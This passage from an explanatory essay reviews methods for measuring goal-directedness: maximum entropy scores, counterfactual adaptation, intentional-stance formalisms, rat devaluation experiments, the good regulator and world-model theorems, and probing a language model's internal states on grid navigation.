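MacDermott and colleagues instead compare predictions based on the goal with chance. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, captures how well a noisy maximiser of some utility function would predict the system's decisions. For each level of success, they use the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that they assume as little as possible beyond the goal. They then choose the level that best predicts the system's decisions.

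Suppose a mouse can go left or right, there is cheese on one side, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The noisy maximiser that predicts it best also does so 90% of the time. We score predictions by the average logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened:

- Noisy maximiser: 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325
- Chance: ln 0.5 = −0.693

The difference is 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats). A mouse that went towards the cheese half the time would score 0, and one that always went towards it would score 0.693. The score can also be converted to a likelihood ratio. If the mouse gets nine of ten choices right, its choices favour the noisy maximiser over chance by e^(10 × 0.368), or about 40 to 1.

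Scores add up over decisions, and a decision with more options can contribute more. A high total may therefore mean only that the task was long.

If the goal is unknown, the observer calculates the score for every utility function in some class and keeps the highest. If utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can only want cheese, avoid it or not care, and the score is still 0.368. But if utility can depend on the actions themselves, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, because the class then includes trivial objectives. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting utility depend only on chosen outcomes. With this restriction, however, a mouse looking for a warm lamp may score close to zero if the observer records only the cheese.

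On a small grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, the best policy scored 37.8 when measured against its real reward and the goal was a single square. When any of four squares would do, it scored only 18.9, because more policies do well at an easy task. When a neural network searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed between 32 and 35, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if its goal was only those squares. With a single goal square, the network's average was 34.3, below the 37.8 for the real reward. Such a search can get stuck at a local maximum, so the score for an unknown goal is only a lower bound.

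In another test, some policies acted at random 10% of the time and otherwise pursued the reward. They scored only 2.4 for that reward, but 26.1 for the best-fitting function the network could find. A likely reason is that a noisy maximiser rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, such as stepping off the cliff, while these policies made them as often as minor ones. A system that pursues one goal most of the time can therefore look far more directed towards another if its serious mistakes are as common as its minor ones.

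The measure also can't distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse can affect whether it gets the cheese only by opening a door, it must score at least as high for the door being open as for getting the cheese.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it may classify a rock that happens to fit a pipe as an agent. They propose a *counterfactual adaptation* test of whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

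In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it tries to go left, the probability is 30%.

Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the opposite way from the one it tries three quarters of the time. These probabilities swap, so a mouse that wants cheese and has learned about the ice should try to go left. A mouse with a fixed habit of going right will keep trying to go right. As with the rat and its levers, the two explanations predict different behaviour only when the environment changes.

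The mouse must be able to find out about the change, for example through repeated trials. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat a trained model much like the thermostat. The finished policy generally fails the test because it no longer changes, while the training process passes. They regard this as an insight into where simple agents get their goal-directedness, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know what the finished model will pursue.

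MacDermott and colleagues object that the result depends on how the observer draws the causal model. The observer has to label some variables as *mechanisms*, such as how slippery the ice is, and the same mouse can pass the test under one labelling and fail it under another. The test also gives only a yes or a no. A change in behaviour isn't enough by itself to show a goal, since a mouse that panicked on slippery ice would also change its steps. The observer should check that the new behaviour works better than the old one would have.

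### Goals from inputs and outputs alone

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system only by how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. An observer imagines an environment in which some event counts as success. If no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment, the observer may treat the system as if it believed it was there and wanted to succeed. The imagined environment needn't resemble the real one.

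They show that behaviour that is optimal for a goal remains optimal later for an updated version of that goal. The update uses what the system has since done and observed, as expected, but also assumes that the system hasn't succeeded yet.

Suppose Eve wants to get a message to a friend at least once. She sends an email that has a 90% chance of arriving. The friend will go to a café if it arrives and stay at home otherwise. Eve can also leave a note in one of the two places. She should leave it at the friend's home, because the note matters only if the email failed. An observer could therefore treat her as if she were certain that the email had failed, although she may think it probably arrived. So even a belief that fits optimal behaviour perfectly may not be the one the system has.

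*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper, proves that a system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some imagined environment if and only if the system never acts at random. For such a system, the observer can imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour permanently prevents success. Random behaviour can't be the only optimal behaviour because it is a mixture of fixed behaviours that would do just as well.

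McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge to Orseau's method, because it means no behaviour is unique to agents. The challenge is serious for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by optimality alone, but less so for Orseau and colleagues, who give each hypothesis a weight and compare how well they predict. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet identify which of the many possible goals is most natural, and suspect that considering limits on memory and thought may help.

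Such limits do change the result. For example, a driver must turn off at the second of two identical junctions but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns or never turns, he fails. If he turns with probability 1/2 at each junction, he succeeds with probability 1/4, and no other strategy does as well without memory.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their case against behavioural measures has four main premises:

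- **Ability:** These measures confuse wanting something with being able to get it. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one that wanders at random.
- **Detail:** Goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry.
- **Other agents:** When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. One mouse may walk away from the cheese as a bluff. The calculations quickly become impossible.
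- **Rival interpretations:** On Dennett's approach, several interpretations can predict equally well, and each is then equally valid.

They conclude that a measurement reveals only how a system relates to the observer's model of it.

A system can have a goal and still score low because it lacks ability. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since they regard their score as a measure of evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a partial remedy by Everitt and co-authors, who first estimate a system's capabilities and then compare its behaviour with the best it could do with them. The difficulty with two mice is in the calculation, and the mice may have definite goals that nobody can compute.

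The other two premises are harder to answer, but Dennett (1991) offers a reply in *Real Patterns*. He considers pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of black bars with a few wrong dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. When 1% of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of the wrong dots takes about 73 bits. When 25% are wrong, it takes about 730 bits, and when half are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description is shorter than listing every dot, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with different senses might notice different patterns in the same picture, and all of those patterns would be real.

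Likewise, recording 1,000 of the mouse's left-or-right choices takes 1,000 bits if the observer knows nothing about it. If the observer knows where the cheese was each time and that the mouse goes towards it 90% of the time, about 469 bits are enough. The saving of 0.53 bits per choice equals the score from MacDermott's measure. The score depends on choosing cheese as the goal, just as the distance from London to York depends on choosing York, but both are facts that another observer could check.

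So Rajcic and Søgaard are right that goal-directedness is relative to a model, but it doesn't follow that it depends only on the observer. Dennett's criterion also explains why a single goal failed to explain the path that changed direction, while an explanation that allowed the goal to change did very well. Finding a good description shows that there is a pattern, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that there isn't.

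Dennett's reply doesn't show that a system has one true goal. Saying that a mouse wants "this cheese" saves the same number of bits as saying it wants "any cheese" until someone swaps the cheese for another piece. If no possible test would separate two goals, behaviour can't show which one the mouse has. An observer should therefore report the goal, the outcomes and the conditions along with the score.

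The criterion is also very easy to meet. A few numbers describe the whole path of a thrown ball, so the path is a real pattern, but the ball is not pursuing a goal. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, considers Dennett's notion of a pattern too weak and indeterminate. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, which also requires a short program for interpreting the physical system as an instance of the pattern.

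*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests another condition, that attributing a goal should add something the mechanical explanations lack. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical mechanism covers all and only these cases. "It wants food" does cover them, so it meets the condition. A simple thermostat has one switch that works in one way, so mentioning its goal adds nothing.

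### When nobody can compute the best behaviour

An observer who doesn't know the optimum can use some of these measures more easily than others.

| Measure | Does the observer have to compute the best behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Agents and devices | Yes, for each possible goal |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Not exactly, but finding what a noisy maximiser would do can be about as hard |
| Counterfactual adaptation | No, but the observer must be able to change what actions do and let the system learn about it |
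| As-if agency by input and output | Yes, to apply it to a real system, though the theorems hold without it |

This is a problem for one of Orseau's own examples, AlphaGo. Calculating how probable its moves are if its goal is to win requires knowing which moves are best, and in most Go positions nobody does. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that their measure may be impossible to compute for large problems. It also requires running different policies in the system's environment.

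But an observer can often predict a system from its goal without knowing the best action. Dennett estimates that an observer who takes the intentional stance can usually rule out about 90% of a chess opponent's legal moves. Many moves, for example, obviously lose a piece for nothing. If the opponent always plays one of the remaining 10%, knowing the goal saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per move. A better analyst might narrow the choice further, so 3.3 bits is a minimum.

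## Can behaviour show that an objective is represented inside the system?

A mouse can score highly on measures of goal-directedness whether or not anything inside it represents cheese. No record of its behaviour can show with certainty whether anything does. A machine that looked up its responses in a table could have behaved identically in every situation observed, however many there were. But an observer can often show that the mouse is very unlikely to work this way.

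### What a table of responses can't do

Suppose a house has 15 places to lie, each at a different temperature, and a cat always picks the warmest. There are 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, ways to rank the places by temperature. A table that lists the warmest place for every ranking would need that many entries, while a cat that compares the places needs only 15 temperatures.

A table with a million entries would cover almost none of the rankings. If a cat using the table picked a place at random for the rest, it would be right about one time in 15. If the cat succeeds on ten new rankings chosen at random, that result is about 15^10, or 577 billion, times as likely if it compares places as if it uses this table.

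This works only if the rankings are new to the system. That is hard to confirm for a language model, because its training data may contain the test questions and their answers.

Knowing how much the system can store also helps. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses an analogy with simple machines that read strings of letters. Some of these machines can follow several possibilities at once. Each has an equivalent that follows only one but is usually far larger. For example, to check whether the 20th letter from the end of a string is an "a", a machine that follows several possibilities needs 21 internal states, while one that follows a single possibility needs 2^20, or about a million. The two produce the same result for every string, but an observer who knows that a machine has only 1,000 states can rule out the larger design.

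Success in new situations is evidence against a lookup table, but not against a short rule. A cat that always walks towards the warmer side of its face will find the warmest place if the temperature rises steadily towards that place, without storing a table or a ranking of places.

A system can play strong chess without planning ahead in any obvious way. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024) trained a network on about 15 billion examples from 10 million games. Each example included an estimate of the chance of winning after a move, made by Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. The trained network estimates these chances itself and plays the move with the highest estimate, without searching ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. There are more than 10^40 possible chess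 positions, so the network can't have memorised most of the positions in its games.

The network estimates its chance of winning and chooses its moves by that estimate, so it represents something very close to its objective. Nobody gave it a way to search, though many people would have taken play this strong as evidence of search. An observer who inferred from its play that it searched and represented an objective could have been right about the objective but wrong about the search.

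### Making the food unpleasant

The cat's test changes which option is best while leaving the objective alone. Psychologists have developed a test that changes how much an animal values an outcome, called *outcome devaluation*. The first report of its effect on a learned action came from Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, published in 1981. The method has three stages:

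1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats the pellets and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After several repetitions, it eats fewer pellets. Rats in a comparison group also get pellets and injections, but at separate times, so they don't learn to avoid the pellets.
3. The lever returns, but pressing it now produces nothing.

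In the final stage, the rats that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

During training, pressing the lever had brought good pellets. If training had only strengthened a tendency to press when the lever is there, making the pellets unpleasant away from the lever should not have weakened that tendency. The rats seem to have learned separately that pressing brings these pellets and that the pellets are now bad, then combined the two. To do this, a rat needs an internal state that stands for the pellets or their value, and must use that state to decide whether to press.

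The last stage leaves out the pellets because, if pressing still produced them, the rat could learn directly that pressing leads to something nasty, and even a pure habit would weaken. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had received amphetamine, which speeds up habit formation, kept pressing for devalued food as long as none arrived. When the food returned, the rats from this group that had received only salt water before the test pressed less.

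The effect of devaluation can depend on the amount of training. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. Devaluation reduced pressing after the shorter training but not after the longer. Psychologists call pressing *goal-directed* if it falls after devaluation and a *habit* if it doesn't. A rat can press eagerly in either case, so its success in earning pellets doesn't show whether it is pressing for them.

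Even the goal-directed rats in the 1981 experiments didn't stop pressing completely, and Dickinson later wrote that he and his colleagues had suspected the remaining presses were habitual. The same animal may therefore perform an action sometimes out of habit and sometimes to reach a goal.

### Does practice always turn goals into habits?

Later results show that the amount of training is a poor guide to how a rat is choosing. In 1985 Colwill and Rescorla reported that pressing remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) trained rats that had to press a fixed or random number of times for each reward, and sensitivity to devaluation seemed to grow with training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, pressing for alcohol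 was still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, although some rats became less sensitive and others more so.

Habits can also appear much sooner than the 1982 result suggests. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that 13 rats, trained with a lever whose arrival marked the start of each trial, were sensitive to devaluation after one session but insensitive by the sixth. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes learning that begins with insensitivity, the reverse of the usual order. An observer therefore has to run the devaluation test, rather than count training sessions, to know whether a particular rat is pressing for food.

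A drop in pressing is stronger evidence that the rat represents the food's value than unchanged pressing is that it doesn't. Pressing might stay the same because the rat does not represent the food's value, because the injections failed to make the food unpleasant, or because the rat represents the value but doesn't use it for pressing. The amphetamine experiment helps to separate these possibilities. The rats with an aversion pressed as much as the others but visited the food tray less, so something in them registered that the food had become bad and affected their visits but not their pressing. Whether a rat uses a representation therefore depends on which behaviour is being considered.

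The test also covers only one outcome. If a rat presses a lever less often for pellets that made it ill, its choice depends on the value of those pellets. This does not show whether the rat ranks food, warmth and safety on a single scale.

### The good regulator theorem

A rat can adjust its pressing in this way only if it has learned what pressing produces. Some theorists have tried to prove that any successful system must contain knowledge of this kind. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

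A regulator sees the state of a system and acts, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. A good regulator, in the theorem's sense, makes the outcome as predictable as possible. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy, which is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely. By the theorem, the simplest regulator that gives the outcome the lowest possible entropy always takes the same action in the same state. Randomising between actions that lead to different outcomes would make the outcome less predictable.

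The "model" in the title is this rule from states to actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the rule may give the same action for every state. Suppose a cellar stays at 12 degrees if its door is shut and takes on the outside temperature if the door is open. Keeping the door shut gives the cellar's temperature an entropy of zero whatever the weather. A door rusted shut is therefore a perfect regulator and, by the theorem's standard, a model of the weather. The theorem shows only that a good regulator doesn't add unnecessary randomness to its actions, which is a much weaker result than the one stated in its title.

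### Recovering a model of the world from behaviour

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result by asking more of the system. Their agent must be able to follow many different instructions, including ones that require a long series of steps. They assume that:

- the world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in
- each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability
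- the agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions
- the agent doesn't act at random.

A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any agent could achieve. This is a *regret bound*, where δ is the largest fraction of that highest probability that the agent may lose.

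The proof shows how to use the agent's choices to find the probabilities that govern its world. Suppose that pressing a lever delivers a pellet 30% of the time, and an observer who doesn't know this figure instructs a robot to do one of two things:

- ring a bell, then press the lever ten times and get at most r pellets
- flash a light, then press the lever ten times and get more than r pellets.

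The robot's first action shows which of these it is trying to do. If it is optimal, it chooses as follows.

| r | Probability of at most r pellets | Probability of more than r pellets | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Light |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Light |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Light |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Bell |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Bell |

The robot switches from the light to the bell when r reaches 3. The observer can infer that the lever delivers a pellet between about 26% and 36% of the time, without watching anyone press it. Asking about more presses would narrow the range.

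A robot with a δ of 0.2 would have to switch at the same point, because choosing wrongly at 2 or 3 would cost it more than a fifth of its possible success. With a δ of 0.4, it could switch at either 2 or 3, so the observer would learn less. In general, if P is the true probability of moving to some state after an action, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

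For a probability of 30%, a δ of 0.2 and a depth of 101, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. Making this limit ten times smaller takes goals about 100 times as deep.

The result holds only for goals with more than one step. An agent that cares only about the immediate outcome of its next action needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices give no useful bounds on those probabilities.

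They also tested the method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent allowed to lose half of its possible success could choose between the bell and the light by tossing a coin, and the observer would learn nothing from its choice.

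The extension also covers worlds the agent can't fully see, even one where every state looks the same, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. In such a world, an agent can do as well as possible by choosing its first action carefully and then moving at random until it happens to meet the goal. It must know the relevant probability to make the first choice, but it may reach the goal without noticing. If the goals are instead about what the agent observes, and it observes nothing useful, it no longer needs to know how the world works.

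### A model of the world is not an objective

The robot's answers show what it has learned about the lever, but not whether it likes pellets. The observer supplied every goal, and the theorem also holds for a robot that does nothing until someone gives it an instruction. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning finds behaviour from a goal and a model of the world, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from behaviour and a model, and their method finds a model from behaviour and a goal. An observer who has only the behaviour lacks both the goal and the model.

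The theorem gives some support to a weaker claim about objectives. If a robot responds properly to many different instructions, something inside it must change with the instruction and affect what the robot does. That internal change could count as representing the goal the robot has been given, but it doesn't show what, if anything, the robot would pursue without instructions.

"Contain" also has a weak sense here. Richens and colleagues say that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, but that they haven't shown that the agent uses it to plan. A table of correct answers to the questions about the bell and the light would also encode the probability of a pellet, because it would include the point where the answers switch.

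Again, an agent that can handle every goal is unlikely to use a table, because the table would have to be so large. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows roughly as 2 to the power 2^(nm), where n is the depth of the goals and m is the number of states times the number of actions. With two states and two actions, the formula gives about 65,000 goals at depth 1 and 10^77 at depth 2. But the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of n goals for each probability. An observer who tested only those goals would recover the model without ruling out the table.

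### Looking inside a language model

An observer who can inspect the system doesn't have to rely on behaviour alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares what a language model did with what the researchers could read from its internal states. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text picture of a grid showing walls, the model's position and a goal square. The model had to take the shortest route to the goal, choosing one step at a time. The researchers could calculate that route, so in this case they knew the optimum.

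The model's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls. In one set of tests, 97% of its moves were optimal on 7 × 7 grids and 79% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than following habits such as preferring to go right.

However, a useless object did affect the model. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may have learned during training that keys usually help in games.

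They then trained small networks, called *probes*, to read information from the model's internal states:

- **Map:** A probe identified the contents of about 70% of the squares before the model began its written reasoning. Its best guesses for the model's position and the goal were on average less than two steps from the right squares.
- **Distance:** Probes estimated the distance to the goal with an average error of about three steps.
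- **Plan:** After the reasoning, a probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the next five moves all right 7% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing.

After the model reasoned, the map probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to predict. Arghal and colleagues think the model may reorganise its internal states around the action it is about to take.

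They calculated which moves would be best if the decoded map were correct, then compared these with the model's moves. On average, 83% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map. They take this to suggest that many mistakes came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

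This interpretation is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. About 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than the decoded map did. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real grid, depending on its size. The probe had evidently missed information that the model used. Some mistakes will also look correct on an inaccurate map by chance, because two of the four directions often shorten the route in open space.

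Arghal and colleagues got a better match by allowing up to ten possible positions for the model and the goal. But some improvement was inevitable, because a move is more likely to be right for at least one of several maps than for a single map.

### Is the information used?

Being able to decode a quantity doesn't show that the system uses it. Flint's square-root program stored a value that had no effect on its answer. The language model's input text also included the position of the goal, so we would expect its internal states to contain some trace of it.

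A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. To guard against this, Arghal and colleagues made their plan probe predict ten moves at once, so that it couldn't build a route one step at a time. They also tried probes of different sizes. If the probes had been solving the maze themselves, the largest should have done best, but a medium-sized one did better overall.

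An experimenter can test whether a system uses an internal state by changing only that state and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. One method, *activation patching*, copies internal states from one run of a network into another. Arghal and colleagues copied states between runs on paired grids, which required different moves because the position of the model or the goal differed.

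Arghal and colleagues changed the states in a single layer of the network in 456 attempts, and the model's move never changed. The move did change when they patched every layer at once, either at the part of the text that described the grid or at the last point before the answer. But replacing every layer's record of the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so the experiment confirms that the move depends on the grid, but not that it depends on the particular states from which the probes read the map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information may be spread over many layers, and leave the causal link as an open problem.

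Other experiments have had clearer results. Arghal and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Li and co-authors on a network trained to predict moves in Othello. The network's internal states contained a record of the board, and changing that record changed the moves it predicted. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a chess network that played without a separate search program. In selected positions, a probe could predict the network's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the states for the squares involved in future moves made the network worse at choosing its present move. So a network may look ahead internally even when nobody has programmed it to search.

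These experiments altered a system's record of the world or of its future moves. To test for a represented objective, an experimenter would have to alter what the system values, as devaluation does with the rat. Suppose someone found a state in the grid-playing model that marked the goal square as the place to reach, and edited that state to mark keys instead. If the model then went to keys in grids of every shape, while still avoiding walls and taking short routes, that would be strong evidence that the state represents its objective. When Arghal and colleagues moved the goal square, they changed where the goal was but not whether reaching it was the model's objective.

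Even such an edit would not show how specific the objective is. The edited state might represent one particular key, any key or any useful object. Rajcic and Søgaard find this problem both in looking inside a system and in watching its behaviour.
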